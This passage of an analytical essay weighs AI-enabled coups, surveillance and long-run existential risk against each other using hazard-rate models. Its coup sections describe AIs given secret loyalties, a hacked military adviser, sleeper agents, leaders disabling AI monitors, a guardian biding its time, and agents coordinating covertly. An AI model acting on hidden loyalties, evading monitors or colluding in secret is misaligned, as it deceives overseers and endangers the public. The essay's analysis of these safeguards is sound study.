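Caplan also thought that no country could keep an AI breakthrough to itself long enough to dominate the world. So far, open models have lagged only briefly behind the leading ones, which supports him. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn that the leading project could pull far ahead once AI does AI research. They also argue that AI would remove an old check on rulers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but sufficiently advanced AI and robots could replace them all.

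Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to a coup. A head of state could equip the army with robots that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build AIs that seem to serve everybody but secretly serve her, and have them pass this loyalty to each new generation of AIs until some of them controlled weapons. A few people could also keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and propaganda. The plotters might not have to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening. In one example, a group of officers hacks the AI adviser that most of the military uses, and the hacked adviser tells everyone at once that the coup already has the army's support.

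The case rests mostly on reasoning about future systems, although researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a podcast interview with Davidson, puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years at about 10 per cent. That estimate is for a coup in a single country, so it isn't comparable with Caplan's 5 per cent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* explains that a lasting tyranny would first have to dominate much of the world and then eliminate rivals, resistance and change. A guardian with worldwide powers would already dominate much of the world before anyone corrupted it.

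Some protection against terrorists makes a coup easier. A single national AI project would be harder to rob and could spend more on safety, but the government and army would then depend on one supplier. If its AIs had a secret loyalty, nobody outside would know enough to detect it. Davidson and colleagues therefore advise against ever giving one actor sole access to a dangerous ability, and they treat each ability differently:

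- **Hacking:** people who defend critical systems get it first, and others later.
- **Weapons design:** few people get it, but several government bodies oversee them.
- **AI research:** a project's employees and outside auditors get it, so that they can detect secret loyalties.
- **Strategic advice:** nearly everyone gets it.

They do not list virus design, which would probably be little help in taking over a government. AI companies can therefore refuse to help the public with it without adding much to the risk of a coup.

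### Control or distribution

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist with ties to Harvard and OpenAI, reaches a similar conclusion in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), on the blog Windows on Theory. He sees a conflict between controlling AI, which helps against misuse, and distributing it, which helps against concentrated power. He would not call a future good if AI or a few unelected people controlled humanity, however rich everyone was. So he distrusts plans that hand more control to a "good" AI, reduce competition between AI companies, or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few. He accepts narrow restrictions aimed at specific, measurable risks, such as having AI refuse dangerous questions about biology, mainly to gain time for better vaccines, early detection and DNA screening.

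His argument against relying on a good AI is partly practical. A human employee in a secret facility can go home, read the news and realise that she is helping somebody seize power, whereas an AI there has only the information its users give it. He also thinks it would be undemocratic for companies to build AIs that leak government secrets on their own judgement, as Edward Snowden did. He thinks people have "already lost" if they are relying on AI to be a hero, so he wants AI to have the character of someone who carries an elderly neighbour's shopping.

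Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, want AIs to alert independent overseers when somebody asks for help with a coup. Barak partly agrees, because he also wants AI to monitor officials, but he wants democratic institutions to decide in advance what it reports. Nobody can overwhelm an AI monitor with documents, and people can erase its memory afterwards, so they could safely show it more secrets than any human inspector. Under either plan, a leader preparing a coup would try to switch the monitor off first, so it has to report to somebody the leader doesn't control.

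Barak is less convincing on access. He argues that if AI is reliable enough for national security, companies should be able to make it safe enough for the public, and that failures in secret projects are harder to notice. The second point is strong. The first is weaker because a public service has to withstand every malicious customer, and a single failure involving engineered germs could do unacceptable harm.

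### When fear does the damage

The best reply to all these warnings is that a successful attack would bring harsh rule anyway. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who argues for letting inspectors look for anthrax by asking whether people would rather lose "sovereignty over your freezer, or sovereignty over your life". But after a plague, people might lose both. Bostrom suggests building surveillance in calm times because he also fears harsh rule after an attack.

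One of Barak's scenarios supports this reply, although he wrote it as a warning about panic. Terrorists use AI to carry out a serious but not catastrophic attack. The American government then restricts all new models to the AI companies and the security services. China starts a secret programme, each side fears the other, and eventually one of them is tempted to strike first. The attack leads to the concentration of power that Barak fears most, so preventing the attack would have protected freedom as well as lives.

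The reply supports air filters and vaccines better than it supports cameras, since a half-built camera network would help an emergency government take control faster. Caplan also argues that fear can do harm before any attack, because the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever large movements believe that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger.

### Adding up the two risks

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two dangers trade off. Suppose that governments can increase protective power in steps, from none to nearly total. With no protective power, the chance of a devastating attack this century is 32 per cent, and each step halves it. The chance of a lasting tyranny starts at 0.5 per cent, and each step doubles it. After *p* steps, the total risk in per cent is roughly 32 × (½)ᵖ + 0.5 × 2ᵖ. This sum is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which both disasters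 happen.

| Steps of protective power | Attack risk (%) | Tyranny risk (%) | Total (%) | Total if each step raises tyranny risk by only half (%) | Total if each step cuts attack risk to a quarter (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 0.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 32.5 |
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 17 | 16.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 9.1 | **4** |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | **8** | 5.7 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 10 | **4.5** | 8.1 |
| 5 | 1 | 16 | 17 | 4.8 | 16 |

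In the basic case, total risk is lowest after three steps, because a fourth would remove 2 points of attack risk but add 4 of tyranny risk. If each step did more to stop attacks, as in the last column, total risk would be lowest after two. If good safeguards made each step add less tyranny risk, it would be worth taking four, and both risks would be lower than in the basic case. Safeguards on the protector therefore also reduce the risk of attack, because they make it worth taking more steps.

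The model can also include emergency rule, for example by assuming that one attack in four would lead to a lasting tyranny. With no protective power, the risk of tyranny would then be 8.5 per cent, nearly all of it from attacks. Two steps of added protective power would reduce the risk to 4 per cent, but four would bring it back to 8.5. Under these assumptions, even someone who cared only about freedom would want some protection, but not the maximum available.

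Two people can accept every number in the basic case and still choose differently. Suppose Anna thinks a lasting tyranny is four times as bad as a devastating attack, because the survivors of an attack could rebuild free countries. She should stop after two steps, with an 8 per cent risk of attack and a 2 per cent risk of tyranny. Ben thinks the attack is four times as bad, because people under a tyranny are at least alive. He should take four steps, with a 2 per cent risk of attack and an 8 per cent risk of tyranny. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement. Caplan shows how hard the comparison is. He notes that even in Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge killed a larger share of the people than any other totalitarian regime, 75 per cent were still alive after three years. Yet he wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction.

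Real protection doesn't come in equal steps, and nobody has measured either curve. The model also treats all protection as a source of power, but air filters reduce the risk of attack without giving the protector more power. A world that had them would need less of the other kinds of protection.

### Limits on the protector

Writers have proposed several ways to make protective power less dangerous, and some imagined futures include them.

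| Safeguard | How it helps | How it can fail | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mandate | The protector may act only against a few named dangers | The protector stretches the definition of danger | Tegmark's gatekeeper, Scher and colleagues' treaty |
| Expiry date | The power ends after a fixed time | The holder refuses to give it up | Goertzel's nanny, Buterin's temporary cut in computing power |
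| Split control | Nobody can use the power alone | The holders collude, or all rely on the same AI | Buterin's chip signatures, *AI 2040*, one version of Bostrom's panopticon |
| Public audit | Outsiders can notice abuse | Auditors see too little, or attackers learn too much | *AI 2040*, Brin's city of open cameras |
| Monitoring machines, not people | Most of private life stays unobserved | People do most things through machines | Scher and colleagues' treaty, *AI 2040* |

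Bostrom's argument supports a narrow mandate. He notes that the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, such as making a plague. It does not support policing ordinary crime or dissent. Caplan would prefer to keep many independent countries. A worldwide authority would preserve most of that variety if it had power only over DNA orders, but not if it could search any home.

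To divide control over military AI, Davidson and colleagues want armies to buy from several suppliers, but they point out that this achieves little if all the suppliers use one project's AI to build their systems. Within a company, they would have different teams write an AI's rules, prepare its training data and train it, so that nobody could insert a secret loyalty alone, though two people could still conspire to do so.

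Auditors need access to more than the finished AI. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had given an AI. Teams with access to its training data found the objective, while a team that could only question the AI did not. A government that let inspectors question its guardian AI but kept the training data secret would offer a weak guarantee.

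Barak would protect privacy by letting AI monitors, but no humans, read people's conversations with AI. Strict rules would limit what the monitors could report and how long anyone could keep the data. This relies on his view that today's AIs fail by misreading a task or taking it too far, and don't conspire to pursue their own goals. The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits that view, because hundreds of agents coordinated in secret. Such coordination is worrying in a system where AIs are supposed to report one another.

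Some of the hopeful futures have hardly any of these safeguards. Nobody could audit Tegmark's protector god, because it hides. The Culture relies on the good character of its Minds, which is the kind of defence Barak rejects, although its citizens are free to leave. *AI 2040* has the most safeguards, and Barak was pleasantly surprised that it includes open research and wide access to AI. But it ends by giving AI final control over nuclear weapons, with no expiry date. Governments could require both countries to renew that control every ten years, but then someone who had seized power could wait for it to lapse and launch the weapons, which is what the AI's control is meant to prevent.

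## Whether small yearly risks add up over centuries

A danger small enough to ignore in any one year can be almost certain to occur within ten thousand years. An AI that controls nuclear weapons indefinitely has to avoid disaster every year for as long as people live under it. The same goes for the inspectors, air filters and guardians in the other hopeful futures. Most of these depictions cover a few years or decades, but they usually present that period as the start of something lasting.

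### A risk that stays the same

The *hazard rate* is the chance of catastrophe in a given period, provided none has happened before it. If the yearly rate never changes, the chance of surviving 1,000 years is the chance of surviving one year, raised to the power of 1,000. At a yearly rate of 0.1 per cent, that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. Over 10,000 years, it is about one in 22,000.

| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
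|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 37% | 0.004% | practically none |
| 0.1 per cent | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01 per cent | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| One in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

The chance of survival depends almost entirely on the yearly risk multiplied by the number of years, so a world with a tenth of the yearly risk can expect to last about ten times as long. A 99 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years requires a yearly risk of about one in a million.

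This is far stricter than the target in the earlier example, where the world faces eight attempted attacks a year and the authorities let one succeed every thousand years on average. That world would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one successful attack in its first thousand years. To have a 99 per cent chance of going 10,000 years without one, it would have to stop all but about one in eight million attempts.

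How much this matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. Civilisation might recover from the death of 15 per cent of its people, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, there would be about ten such disasters in 10,000 years, which would be terrible but might not end civilisation. Humanity could not recover from extinction or from a tyranny that is never overthrown, so either could happen only once.

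Nobody knows the true yearly risk, and this uncertainty makes long-term survival more likely than the average estimate suggests. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.001 per cent a year. The chance of surviving 1,000 years is then nearly 50 per cent, because the world would almost certainly survive at the lower rate. A constant risk of 0.5 per cent, roughly the average of the two, would leave less than a 1 per cent chance. People who had survived the first few centuries could reasonably conclude that the lower rate was the true one, so their estimate of the risk would fall even though the world had become no safer.

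### Why a dangerous present means a short future

A constant risk also limits how much the future is worth, as the philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* (2023). Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the risk of extinction in each century. The first century's value counts only if humanity survives it, which has a chance of 1 − *r*, and the second's only if humanity survives both, which has a chance of (1 − *r*)². Adding up all future centuries gives the future an expected value of *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

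At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the chances of surviving through each successive century are 0.8, 0.64, 0.512 and so on, which add up to 4. The whole future is then worth only four centuries of life. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, it is worth almost a thousand.

Removing all of this century's risk, but none of the risk in later centuries, would raise the value of the future from four centuries to five if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and from 49 to 50 if it is 2 per cent. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk. Many people who think the present risk is very high also think that reducing it has astronomical value, and Thorstad argues that the first belief undermines the second.

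He checks whether more generous assumptions would rescue them. If life keeps improving, so that the second century is worth twice as much as the first and the third three times as much, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of a present century when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 present centuries when it is 0.2 per cent. If every century is instead worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever is worth only five-ninths of a century when the risk is 20 per cent.

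The same calculation applies to optimistic visions of the future. Cures and abundance make each century more valuable, but they don't change how many centuries people can expect to have. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it in every century would raise that number from four to nine.

### The time of perils

Thorstad thinks the best answer to this problem is to suppose that the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which people have become powerful enough to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. If they survive long enough to learn, the risk drops and a very long future becomes possible.

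A later fall in risk helps only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad supposes a 20 per cent risk in each dangerous century and 0.1 per cent in each century afterwards, then calculates the value of cutting the present century's risk by a tenth. The cut is worth 16 centuries of life if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8 if it lasts ten, and only 0.1 if it lasts fifty. He compares this to a person with a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend, who should do almost anything to survive it. Someone who faced the same daily chance for a whole year would do better to enjoy the time left.

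Thorstad then asks why anyone should expect the danger to end. Pessimists usually say that risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be more destructive still. Sagan hoped that humanity would become wiser, and the philosopher Toby Ord thinks it could acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad says this lacks detail. He points out that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people, so merging all countries into one would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most twenty. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. To reach one in a million a year, or about one in 10,000 a century, the risk would have to fall by a factor of nearly 1,700.

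These doubts are fair, but Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that AI puts civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the risks, a question he says is too large for his paper. Several of the hopeful futures depict this outcome, so his scepticism about wisdom does not settle whether those futures could last.

### A risk that keeps falling

Ord's own answer, in *The Precipice* (2020), is to aim for *existential security*, a state in which the total remaining risk to humanity's future is low and stays low. Michael Aird quotes the main passages in *What is existential security* (2020). Ord thinks a risk of 1 per cent a century would be an excellent start but not enough, because people would last only another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time our species has already survived. But if each century's risk were a tenth smaller than the last, falling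 from 1 per cent to 0.9 and then 0.81, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe would be over 90 per cent.

Ord compares this to a budget. Each generation uses up some of a fixed amount of risk, and the amount used has to shrink over time so that the total stays within the budget. The risks per year or per century must add up to a finite sum, and they may not do so even if they shrink towards zero. The table compares three worlds that each face a 10 per cent risk in their first century.

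| Centuries survived | Risk stays at 10% | Risk falls as 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%… | Risk falls as 10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, 0.6%… |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 85% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 84% |
| 1,000 | practically none | 47% | 84% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 37% | 84% |

In the middle world, the risk in century *n* is 10 per cent divided by *n*. The sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on grows without limit, because the third and fourth terms together exceed a half, as do the next four, the next eight and so on. The chance of surviving therefore falls towards zero, though very slowly. In the last world, the risk in century *n* is 10 per cent divided by *n*². The sum 1 + ¼ + ⅑ and so on never exceeds 1.65, so the chance of surviving never drops below 84 per cent.

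The middle world would still have better than a one in three chance of lasting a million years, and most people would accept that. Aird makes a similar point about Ord's definition. If the last stars will die in a trillion years and people reduce the risk to one in 100 trillion a year, the total risk over that time will be only about 1 per cent, even if the yearly risk never falls further. The yearly risk has to keep falling only if the future has no end, but a constant risk must be extremely small to make even a long, finite future likely.

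Ord gives two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some work reduces risk in every later century, such as founding good institutions or learning how catastrophes happen. There may also be a limited number of dangerous things to invent, so that people eventually reach a technological ceiling and face no new threats. If twenty dangerous inventions remained and each had a 1 per cent chance of ending civilisation before people learned to control it, the total risk would be about 18 per cent, with no further risk from new inventions after the last one. But if one such invention kept appearing every century, the risk would stay at 1 per cent a century.

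### Whether richer societies buy enough safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses an economic model to give another reason for the risk to fall. It begins with a simple case in which the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then the rate at each level of technology multiplied by the time spent there, added up over all levels, so faster progress reduces it. A society that took 100 years to cross a stage with a yearly risk of 0.5 per cent would have a 39 per cent chance of catastrophe during that stage. If it took 50 years, the chance would be 22 per cent.

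In this model, stagnation eventually ends in disaster, because any constant yearly risk above zero adds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and after enough repetitions one would end in disaster.

Faster progress helps only if the later stages are safer, and it may also fail if dangerous technology speeds up and protection does not. In an example from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, safeguards improve at a fixed pace. Slow growth in technology then leaves a finite total risk and some chance of lasting survival, whereas faster growth makes the total infinite and the chance zero. This is a serious problem for visions based on AI, because AI could make designing a virus ten times faster while treaties and construction take as long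 as before.

Their main model explains why later stages might be safer. New technology raises both consumption and the yearly risk, but a government can lower the risk by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for disease detection. A poor society gives up nothing, because extra goods are worth a great deal to it. As people grow richer, each extra purchase adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so giving up consumption for safety becomes more worthwhile. The risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Others later proposed the same pattern for pollution.

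Whether the risk falls fast enough depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to people's wellbeing, the yearly risk eventually falls as it does in the middle world of the table, and catastrophe is certain in the end. If each doubling adds less than the one before, the total risk is finite. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence favours the second case. With typical figures from economics and a present risk of 0.1 per cent a year, their simulated world starts getting safer in about 25 years and has a 65 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Jumping ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

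This safety is expensive. In the simulation, the economy's potential grows by 2 per cent a year, but under the paper's formulas people's consumption eventually grows by only 0.8 per cent. After two centuries at those rates, safety would take up roughly nine-tenths of what people could otherwise consume. They would still be richer than today, but much less free to use their inventions than most hopeful visions suggest.

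The model also assumes that a society which held its consumption steady and put all its new wealth into safety could bring the risk down. If it couldn't, the only choices would be catastrophe or an endless fall in living standards. This amounts to assuming that defence can keep up with attack, which seems reasonable for diseases that filters can stop but much more doubtful for mirror bacteria in the soil.

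Thorstad criticised an earlier version of the model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when the worst threats come from technology itself. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the present version meets this objection. Thorstad also doubts that governments would choose well, since every country benefits from safety but would prefer others to pay for it, and that objection still stands. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the forum version of Thorstad's paper, thought Aschenbrenner's original result depended on safety research cutting the risk exponentially and fast enough, and nobody has shown that it does.

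Speed would also make no difference if the danger came from inventing things instead of living with them. Bostrom's urn suggests this view, in which each invention is a draw from the urn and carries its own risk. Twenty draws at 1 per cent each leave an 82 per cent chance of survival whether they take ten years or a thousand, and a society that stopped drawing would be safe. Both kinds of danger probably exist. Building the first superintelligence is a one-time risk, while a published recipe for a plague remains a threat every year until people have a defence against it.

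In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Growth could still be too fast, however. Their simulation assumed growth of 2 per cent a year, whereas the economy in *AI 2040* grows by about 85 per cent a year.

### Which protections improve with time

The four answers that post-AGI depictions give differ in what would happen to the hazard rate if people simply kept doing the same thing.

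If a vision of the future leaves these threats out and nothing in it protects against them, the yearly risk in the world it describes will probably rise. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) models a civilisation in which a number of actors each have the same small chance every year of using a weapon that ends it. If the number of actors stays constant and the civilisation has an even chance of lasting 600 years, 1 per cent yearly growth in that number would cut the 600 years to about 190. Doubling every year would cut it to about nine. If everyone had an expert AI adviser, the number of such actors might grow at a rate closer to doubling than to 1 per cent a year, at least at first.

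Surveillance leaves a roughly constant yearly risk. A police force that misses one attacker in 10,000 will keep doing so unless it improves, and attackers learn from each failed plot. The force may also decay. After a century without an attack, voters may cut the budget of an expensive system that watches everyone and never seems to find anything. For the risk to keep falling, the authorities would have to get better at detection every generation, or fewer people would have to want to attack.

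Defence looks more promising, because protection against a particular threat can last. Once every building has clean air, airborne germs remain a minor danger in later centuries, as long as people keep changing the filters. If the number of possible weapons is finite, the yearly risk falls as people build defences against each one, which is the case Ord describes. It would not fall if society kept making new weapons possible, as programmers do when they introduce new flaws with each update.

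The risk from a guardian AI comes mostly at the start. If its makers gave it the right goals and it never changes, the danger is over. Suppose a guardian has a 5 per cent chance of being disastrous and is otherwise perfect. A world that relies on it has a 95 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, while a world with a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year has almost no chance of lasting that long. The guardian is the riskier choice only for the first 51 years, by which time the steady risk has also added up to about 5 per cent.

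This is the strongest argument for a guardian, but it doesn't follow that people should build one quickly. Each year of delay adds another 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe. If a year of research would cut the chance of a disastrous guardian from 5 per cent to 4.8 per cent, waiting is worthwhile, and it stays worthwhile until the yearly improvement drops below the yearly risk. Someone who puts the present risk at 20 per cent a century, or 0.22 per cent a year, should require about twice as much yearly improvement to justify waiting.

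### Institutions that do not wear out

The calculation for the guardian assumes that the guardian never changes. Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today, or any descended from them, could last for millions of years. Human history supports his doubt, since members die and their successors reinterpret the rules or lose interest. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI would remove this limit. An institution run by AI could store its goals exactly, keep copies in many places, and check its working systems against the originals. They conclude that it could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, provided that no outside power could overthrow it.

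The claim about copying is plausible. Suppose each copy of a guardian's goals has an independent 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the system compares all the copies annually and corrects any that differ from the majority. With five copies, the chance that most of them fail in the same year is about one in 100,000. With eleven, it is about one in two billion. Adding a few copies each century would take very few resources and make this risk fall fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite, which no police force could achieve.

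Copying a guardian's goals protects them against accidental change but doesn't correct a mistake in the original, so it would preserve a cruel goal as faithfully as a kind one. Ord counts a dystopia from which nobody can recover as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. A guardian that locked in a tyranny would therefore have caused such a catastrophe on its first day, however small the yearly risk afterwards.

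People could keep the ability to correct the guardian, but this brings back a recurring risk. Suppose governments renewed its powers every ten years and one renewal in a hundred went badly wrong, perhaps because somebody used it to seize control. Over a thousand years there would be 100 renewals, and the chance that all of them went well would be about 37 per cent, the same as with a steady risk of 0.1 per cent a year. Renewals would have to become rarer or safer over time, for instance by letting people change only a few things and requiring more agreement for each change. Centuries of good behaviour by the guardian would make this more reasonable, but a guardian waiting for a chance to seize power would also behave well.

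### Whether settling space spreads the risk

Sagan thought that every civilisation would have to settle other planets to survive. If a catastrophe destroyed one planet, people on the others would carry on. The astronomer Milan Ćirković defends this view at length, and Elon Musk gives it as one of his main reasons for wanting to colonise Mars.

If ten space settlements each face an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all ten in the same century is one in a hundred billion billion. But if there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each century of something that destroys all of them together, the total risk is about 0.1 per cent, and a thousand settlements would be no safer than ten. People would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting 100 centuries and a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000. Settling space would have cut the risk by a factor of about eleven,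 which is valuable, but the remaining risk would not fall over time.

Whether the settlements are independent depends on the threat. They would be nearly independent for asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad points out that these are a tiny part of the danger. Ord puts all natural risks together at about one in 10,000 this century, compared with one in six for all risks, and attributes most of the rest to misaligned AI and engineered pandemics. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could take over the Earth and then fail against a few stubborn colonists on Mars, or that the designers of a deadly germ could not get it to another planet.

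He is right about AI, because a program can reach Mars by radio in minutes. He is perhaps too pessimistic about germs. A lone attacker might infect everybody on Earth but have no way to reach a settlement months away by spacecraft, where officials could quarantine arriving passengers. This would work only if the settlement could survive without supplies from Earth. Ćirković argues that settlements around different stars would be safer, because nothing travels faster than light, so people might have years of warning. Thorstad accepts this but notes that such settlements are many millennia away, too late to shorten the time of perils.

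Settlements could also become a danger to one another. Thorstad cites the political scientist Daniel Deudney among those who think settling space would raise the risk of extinction, for instance by contributing to war. Technology for pushing asteroids off course could be used as a weapon. Ord advises against developing it even to protect the Earth, because miners or armies with it would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the planet than away from it. A civilisation spread across the solar system would probably have many such miners.

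If each of ten settlements had a 0.1 per cent chance per century of starting a war that destroyed all the others, the combined risk would be about 1 per cent per century. That is no better than staying on one planet with a 1 per cent risk, and each additional settlement would raise it. A single AI guarding all the settlements might keep the peace, but a flaw in it could destroy them all.
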